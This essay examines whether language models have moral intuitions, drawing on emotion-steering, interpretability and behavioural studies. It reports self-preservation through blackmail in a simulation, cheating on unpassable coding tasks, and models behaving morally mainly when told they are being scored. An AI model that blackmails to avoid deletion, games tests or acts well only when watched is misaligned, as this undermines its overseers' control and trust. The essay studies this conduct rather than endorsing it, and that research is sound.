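In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity and averaged it for each emotion to get a typical pattern, or vector. They could then measure how active the vector for an emotion such as despair was at any moment. They could also add the vector to the model's activity or subtract it, which they call steering.

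They first applied this to preferences, asking the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rating each activity as chess players are rated. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low. Adding the blissful vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that gained 212 points would be chosen about 77% of the time over one it had been evenly matched with.

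Steering also changed what the model did. In one simulation, the model worked for a company and discovered that an executive who might be about to wipe it was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of runs when steered slightly towards desperation, and in none when steered by the same amount away from desperation or towards calm. In a set of programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example of the increased cheating, the model's writing showed no sign of desperation.

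Most of these results concern conduct rather than moral judgement, and a desperate person may steal while still thinking it wrong. In the test that comes closest to moral judgement, the researchers subtracted the nervousness vector. The model then blackmailed Kyle more often and wrote few of its usual moral reservations. In one run it called the blackmail "ethically justified". Elsewhere, the "angry" vector became active as the model refused to help design features that would exploit children's developing brains. Prinz thinks that moral judgements are made of emotions such as anger. On his view, this would be about as close as a machine has come to making a moral judgement, provided that the anger did not have to be felt.

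Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and say that they don't imply any subjective experience. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of the user or of a character in a novel. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity for the assistant's own mood, though the model might represent one in another way. The states are better evidence of functional valence than of felt valence, but their effects don't line up neatly with valence, since steering towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail rarer. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in brains.

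Researchers can also change a model's moral choices without using an emotion vector. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) derived a direction in models' internal activity from histories of moral conduct. Adding it made models choose the moral option more often, and subtracting it made them choose the self-serving one. On a separate set of moral stories, both adding and subtracting the direction had the expected effect in five or six of eight models, depending on the measure. Emotion-like states do influence what models do, but that doesn't show that moral choice in a model requires them.

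### Do models want or value anything?

The activity ratings are some evidence of valuing in the basic sense, because they show a fairly orderly ranking that guides choices. They are weaker evidence of wanting. The model picked an option by letter and nothing happened as a result, so the ratings can't show that it would make any effort to get what it picked. The blackmail runs are stronger evidence of wanting, since the model took steps to prevent its own deletion, though only in a simulation. On Stalnaker's definition, which requires only a disposition to act in suitable ways, it wanted to survive. A small push could remove this want, but the want could still have been real, just as hunger is real even though eating removes it.

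A ranking that changed from day to day would hardly count as a set of values. MINT describes a 2025 study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum. GPT-4 and Claude were highly consistent with themselves, while Llama 2 was not. The models disagreed with each other a great deal. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79% of cases, and Claude Haiku cleared the narrator in 87%. A model can therefore have a consistent outlook that differs sharply from another model's.

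Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences before and after post-training. The two sets of preferences were very similar, except that the model rated harmful and unsafe tasks lower after post-training. The model therefore acquired most of its preferences by learning to predict human text, and post-training strengthened the ones that look most like morality.

### One system for theft and bad manners

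An intuition that theft is wrong should differ in some way from a dislike of bad manners. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for such a difference inside 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a few words. In some pairs, the worse phrase was immoral, such as mocking a crying child rather than comforting one. In others, it was imprudent, rude, ugly or badly reasoned.

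They then located, in each model, ten attention heads that affected the moral answer. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. The heads mattered just as much for prudence, manners, taste and reasoning as for morality. Removing them cut a model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter under each of these standards. On 400 moral scenarios that the researchers had not written, removing the heads reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

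The heads performed this function even when the text contained no request for a judgement. This is evidence against the idea that a model merely retrieves the sentence that usually follows a moral question, as the one-line program does. The model seems to routinely evaluate what it reads.

But the evaluation is not specifically moral. The models can tell the standards apart, and they agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time about which one a case involved. Yet when Liga and colleagues removed the information about the category from eight of the models, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. Joyce would say that such a model prefers comforting to mocking without much use of the idea that one *mustn't* mock. The result would count more heavily against models if we knew that people had separate machinery for morality, but psychologists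 disagree about whether they do. Haidt, for example, treats moral judgement as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation.

### Three readings

On the most sceptical reading, models have no moral intuitions and only reproduce the kind of thing people write about moral questions. Freire and colleagues discuss why this is hard to rule out: a right answer may come from the training text instead of an assessment of the case. If the sceptic is correct, models' verdicts should go wrong when a case lacks familiar cues, vary with irrelevant wording, and have little connection to how the models act. The hidden-facts experiment and the bias towards "no" fit these predictions well.

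The sceptic has a harder time explaining why models evaluate things without being asked, and why some internal states change their preferences and behaviour together. The sceptic can reply that a system needs these mechanisms to predict what people write. That is probably how they arose, but it doesn't show that they aren't evaluating anything. Unstable judgments don't settle the question either, since people also show omission bias and we don't conclude that they lack moral intuitions.

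The second reading is that the models' intuitions are borrowed from people. Someone who has never tasted an oyster can recommend a good oyster bar after reading years of restaurant reviews, but only because other people tasted the oysters. Similarly, a model's verdict that torture is wrong may exist only because people who could suffer wrote about torture. If so, the verdict depends on people having had feelings, even if the model has none.

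If this reading is right, models should share the outlook and the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text, and should do worst on questions that no feeling creature has written about. The first prediction has some support. MINT reports a 2024 finding that models trained mainly on English text expressed individualistic moral beliefs, while those trained on Chinese text put more weight on family and social harmony. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion vectors are largely inherited from human writing. The bias towards "no" doesn't fit the prediction, since people don't have it, but post-training could add its own errors to verdicts that a model had borrowed from people.

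However, the reply is a weak defence of the claim that a system must *itself* be able to feel. If the oyster expert has real judgement about oysters, then such judgement doesn't require tasting them, and a model could likewise have moral intuitions without feeling. If she only passes on other people's judgement, then the model likewise has no intuitions of its own, and the second reading becomes a version of the first.

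Someone who thinks moral intuitions require feeling can retreat to the weaker claim that somebody must have felt something for such intuitions to exist at all. Today's models learned their moral verdicts from human writing, but that doesn't show they couldn't have learned them another way. The program AlphaGo first learned Go from records of human games, but its successor learned to play better using only games against itself. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas nobody has written down what would count as winning in ethics, so a machine without human testimony would have no obvious way to find out that torture is wrong. The weaker claim is therefore plausible, but this argument for it is about how a machine could learn rather than what an intuition is.

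The third reading applies the functional account. A model has real moral intuitions, on this account, if it reaches verdicts without explicit steps and those verdicts extend to unlabelled cases, stay the same when cases are reworded, and affect its other behaviour. Meeting these conditions requires less than having the moral powers described by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think current models lack them. The third reading predicts that the same internal states will shape both verdicts and conduct, and that verdicts will become steadier as models become more capable.

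The models easily meet the first condition. They partly meet the second, since they judge new scenarios well when the relevant facts are easy to see. Results on rewording are mixed. Emotional words swayed GPT-5.1 much less than the small models, and Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less with context than older ones. Newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more, though sensitivity to context is not always a fault.

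Liga and colleagues found components that produce verdicts in one group of models, and Sofroniew and colleagues found states that change conduct in a different model. Neither team showed that what makes a model call blackmail wrong also makes it less likely to commit blackmail. If it does, it would be hard to call the verdict mere imitation, even though the model learned it from people who feel. If a model called blackmail wrong just as firmly while steering made it blackmail Kyle, it would resemble the man who steals from the charity box, and we wouldn't know whether it had an intuition it didn't act on or only the words for one.

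## How the claim could be tested

A direct test of the necessity claim would compare systems that feel with systems that don't, and see which acquire moral intuitions. Nobody can run that test, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels anything. The philosopher Tom McClelland, quoted by the University of Cambridge, thinks we are at best "an intellectual revolution away" from a workable test of consciousness. He relies on common sense to judge that his cat is conscious, but he doesn't trust it about machines because it evolved in a world without artificial creatures.

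Researchers can at least use behaviour as evidence of sentience in animals. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that if a mouse behaves as though it is sentient, the best explanation is that it is. A language model, unlike a mouse, has training data that may contain everything it needs to persuade people that it is sentient. Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. As YFile (2023) reports their definition, a system that isn't sentient uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is, and it need not intend to deceive anyone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly points out that a language model learned to act hurt by imitating others, which we don't suppose of an animal.

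A model's denial that it is conscious is no more reliable than a claim that it is. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models of many sizes more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently said that people are conscious and that they themselves are not, and classifiers applied to the models' internal activity found no clear sign that these denials were untruthful. At most, these results show how the models represent themselves, and they could have learned that representation from text.

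Birch suggests looking below the behaviour for "deep computational markers" of sentience, though he doesn't claim to know what they are. Until they are found, researchers can test whether moral intuitions depend on functional valence, wanting or social coupling by building each into a machine and taking it out again. If they keep human writing out of the training, the machine can't have copied its moral responses from people.

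### Performance and competence

The experimenters would also need to recognise a moral intuition, and a correct answer isn't enough to identify one. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A pupil who copies the answers to an arithmetic test performs well without being competent. Freire and colleagues trace the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it.

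Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose importance varies with context. Finally, moral standards differ between cultures, so evaluators can't use the same correct answers everywhere.

Co-author Joshua May described some possible remedies to UAB Reporter (2026). Models' training data already includes the standard test questions and commentary on them, so evaluators need new questions that can't be answered by guessing. They should also ask each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Finally, they should vary the details of each case to check that a model changes its verdict when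 a detail is morally relevant and keeps it otherwise. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but isn't when planning a surprise party, while whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

Haas and colleagues want both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to make an imitator fail, but an imitator may still pass a particular test. Researchers therefore also need confirmatory tests, which can provide evidence that the relevant considerations produced the answer.

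In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on language models' moral abilities and found little evidence of that kind. All but one of the papers tested verdicts, and 33 also asked for reasons, but none investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the basis for its verdict. Almost all the papers also pointed out the relevant facts to the model, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for it. The hidden-facts experiment in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this help makes a difference. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that irrelevant noise changed the format of models' answers more than their moral content.

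Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons for its verdicts, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Asking for reasons is a better test of considered judgements than of intuitions. Haidt's participants condemned Julie and Mark without being able to say why, and nobody concludes that they had no intuition. Varying the facts to see which ones change the verdict is a fairer test of intuition, and it can be adapted to agents without language.

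### Raising agents without moral language

Researchers could avoid the gaming problem by training agents in a simulated world that contains no human text. The agents would have memory, some ability to plan, and neighbours they could help or harm. One group would regulate its own energy and have a drive that included its neighbours' states. A second would regulate only its own energy, and a third would have no needs and earn points for an unrelated task. During training, the only way to harm a neighbour would be to take its food. The researchers would then introduce a new kind of harm, such as shutting a neighbour out in the cold, and record what the agents did on the first few occasions, before they could learn about it.

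A coupled agent might pass this test too easily. If cold changed a neighbour's expression as hunger does, the agent's drive would rise and it would react as before. A better test would use a harm with no immediate effect, such as a hole that will empty a neighbour's food store overnight. An agent that mended the hole while its neighbour was still well fed would have recognised the harm from its future effect.

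Yoshida and Man have tried part of this. Their agents had no language and helped only when coupled, but the agents never faced a new kind of harm, and the programmers built in the coupling. A fair test of the staged argument would have to let the agents evolve or learn the coupling.

Language models would make more sophisticated inhabitants, but using them would reintroduce the gaming problem. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) placed agents based on language models in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers and gave them different moral dispositions from the start. This helps show which dispositions succeed under which conditions. But it can't show how a creature without moral concepts would acquire them, because the models had already learned those concepts from human writing.

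### Taking the coupling away

A simulation could include a counterpart to the imaginary judge who loses her feelings at fifty. Experimenters would train an agent until it reliably helped its partner, then remove the coupling between them by setting the weight on the partner's drive to zero. If the agent's concern ended at once, that would suggest the coupling was constitutive. If the concern continued, but agents that had never been coupled did not develop any, the coupling would look like a developmental prerequisite. Experimenters could also give other trained agents unlimited energy, so that they no longer had to regulate themselves, and see whether they still responded to their partners' needs.

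The test would be uninformative for agents like Yoshida and Man's because their coupling enters only into the reward, which matters only during learning. The trained network chooses actions from inputs such as the agent's position and energy level. If the experimenters stopped further learning and set the coupling weight to zero, the agent would keep carrying food exactly as before, because nothing it used to make its choices would have changed. If they let it keep learning, it would eventually stop helping, but only because the new reward had retrained it.

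An agent that chose each action by calculating its effect on the combined drive would have the opposite problem. Its designers would have made every choice depend on that number, so it would lose its reason to help as soon as the weight was zero. A more informative experiment would give the agent the current combined drive as one input among several and let training determine how much the agent relied on it.

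Removing an input can also disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to morality, so the experimenters would need to remove an equally important input from other agents for comparison, much as Liga and colleagues compared their ten attention heads with random ones. They would also need to separate judgement from motivation, because an agent that stopped helping might still distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones. A classifier trained on the agent's internal activity could detect this, but it would be weak evidence of judgement, since someone can recognise that an act is harmful without finding it wrong.

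Yoshida and Man fixed the coupling before training and did not remove it afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues came closer by steering emotion-like states in a trained model, but that model had already learned about morality from people.

### Making it costly to avoid harm

A system that gives something up to avoid harm provides better evidence of an aversion than one that only condemns harm. Masserman's monkeys gave up food to avoid harming another monkey, and two groups of researchers have tried similar tests with language models.

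*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested nine models driving tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. All nine models almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the choice. The share of animals they drove over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini.

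These figures come from runs in which the instructions said the model's morality would be scored, among other things, without defining it. In those runs, five of six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals. When the researchers removed the reference to morality, all six killed more than 84%. If a driver spared pigs only when someone was grading her morality, we would doubt that she minded killing them. Even with the reference included, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3% to 18%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

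Brazilek and colleagues gave the tractors plenty of fuel, and none ran out, so the models were not sacrificing anything they needed. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) made survival depend on the choice. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Some of the 11 models tested, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. Others used it up to 36 times in a run, even when they had enough power to survive without it.

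The researchers then added a "guilt" variable that rose whenever an agent used the grid, and a "satisfaction" variable that rose when it cooperated. Together these cut use of the grid by up to 54%. This may not support sentimentalism, because the model was given its guilt as a written description of its own state, and the prompt already called using the grid "a major ethical violation". The model may have been playing a character described as guilty, without feeling any guilt itself.

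Developers train language models to avoid harm, which is another confound. In *CORDA* (2026), models that were told to minimise total harm tended to avoid causing harm directly, even when causing it would have saved more lives. A model that gives something up to spare an animal may likewise be following a trained default.

Homeostatic agents would allow a cleaner test, because experimenters could calculate how an agent would act if it followed its drive alone. Suppose an agent's set point is 10, and its drive is its squared distance from that point plus half its partner's drive. The agent looks only one step ahead. Its partner is at level 6 and about to lose 2 units of energy, which the agent can prevent by using 1 unit of its own. The loss would raise the partner's drive from 16 to 36, which would raise the agent's drive by 10.

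| Agent's energy | Its own drive before and after paying | Cost of paying | What the drive predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 → 9 | 5 | It pays |
| 5.5 | 20.25 → 30.25 | 10 | It is indifferent |
| 4 | 36 → 49 | 13 | It does not pay |

If the agent stopped paying at about 5.5, the coupling would explain everything it did. If it went on paying at level 4, or refused at level 8 because its partner had just robbed somebody, it would be responding to something not included in its drive. The experimenters would still have to rule out miscalculation.

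### Moral rules without words

Turiel asked children questions, and Liga and colleagues built a similar contrast into written phrases. With agents that have no language, experimenters could change how a rule is enforced and watch what the agents do.

An overseer could penalise agents equally for taking a neighbour's food and for crossing a blue square, which hurts nobody. A lamp would light when the overseer had suspended the penalties, and the agents would learn what the lamp meant from other prohibitions. The experimenters would measure how much an agent gave up to avoid each act, whether it still avoided each act in a field with a different overseer, and what it did when the lamp was on. An agent that crossed the blue squares but left the food alone while the lamp was on would show the moral pattern.

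A coupled agent would show that pattern even with no idea of a rule, because taking food would raise its drive whether the lamp was on or off. So the experimenters could also watch what it did when one stranger robbed another and neither stranger's state affected its drive. If it gave up energy to stop the thief, its own aversion would not explain why.

Researchers could also vary harm and aversion separately. During training, some harmless squares would give a painful jolt, and some harmful acts would have little effect on the agent's drive. If agents kept avoiding the jolting squares after the jolts and fines had stopped, as Nichols's finding about disgust suggests they might, aversion might explain the "moral" pattern better than harm does. But the agents might also avoid the squares out of habit, so they would first need to learn that the jolts had stopped.

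### What each view predicts

Sentimentalism yields predictions only if we treat emotion as functional valence. Rationalism is harder to test because it is only the claim that reason *can* be enough. A single uncoupled agent that passed would support it, but one that failed might just have reasoned badly. The staged argument is about a route to moral intuitions, so its predictions are about the order in which abilities appear.

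| Experiment | View | Prediction | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising agents without moral language | Sentimentalism | Only agents with valenced reactions to others' states respond to new harms | Agents without those reactions respond equally well |
| | Rationalism | Agents that reason well enough can respond, even without coupling | Uncoupled agents never respond, however well they reason |
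| | Staged argument | Agents that begin with only their own needs develop reciprocity, then care for kin, then a response to new harms | They respond only if designers give them concern for others |
| Taking the coupling away | Sentimentalism | The response ends at once if valence is constitutive; if it is developmental, only agents that once had it respond | Against the constitutive version, the response survives; against the developmental version, agents that were never coupled respond too |
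| | Rationalism | The agent can still judge harmful acts, though it may be less motivated | It loses the judgement while its other abilities remain intact |
| | Staged argument | Early removal prevents concern from developing; late removal may not end it | Early removal makes no difference |
| Making it costly to avoid harm | Sentimentalism | Weakening the agent's reaction to harm lowers the price it will pay | The price stays the same |
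| | Rationalism | The price can follow morally relevant facts when the reaction is held constant | The price follows only the strength of the reaction, even in agents that reason well |
| | Staged argument | At first, the agent pays more for kin and regular partners than for strangers | It pays as much for strangers from the start |
| Moral rules without words | Sentimentalism | A prohibition backed by strong aversion outlasts its enforcement, even if the act is harmless | Only harm matters, however strong the aversion |
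| | Rationalism | An agent that understands the rules can keep those against harm and drop the rest, even without strong aversion | Only aversion matters, even in agents that understand the rules |
| | Staged argument | The agent separates the two kinds of rule only after it comes to care about others | It separates them before that |

The rats spared strangers as readily as cagemates, which doesn't fit the staged argument's prediction about sacrifices very well. But they were adults of a social species, and concern for kin may have come first in their evolution or upbringing.

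### Feeling and function

Even if every result favoured sentimentalism, the experiments would not show that sensation produced the agents' moral responses. They would show only that those responses depended on a number or a connection in a program. Someone who thought the agents felt their neighbours' hunger would expect the same results as someone who thought they felt nothing. An uncoupled agent that passed every test would not settle the question either, because a defender of the necessity claim could say that it had feelings of some other kind, though he would need a reason to think so.

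These four experiments could test the original claim only if feeling were identical to some function, such as weighing bodily needs. Removing that function would then remove the feeling, and the experimenters could see whether the moral intuition disappeared too. But none of the experiments could show that feeling is identical to a function. Evidence for that would have to come from beings whose feelings are less in doubt. For example, researchers could compare what happens in people's brains when they are thirsty with what happens when their bodies correct their blood acidity without their noticing.
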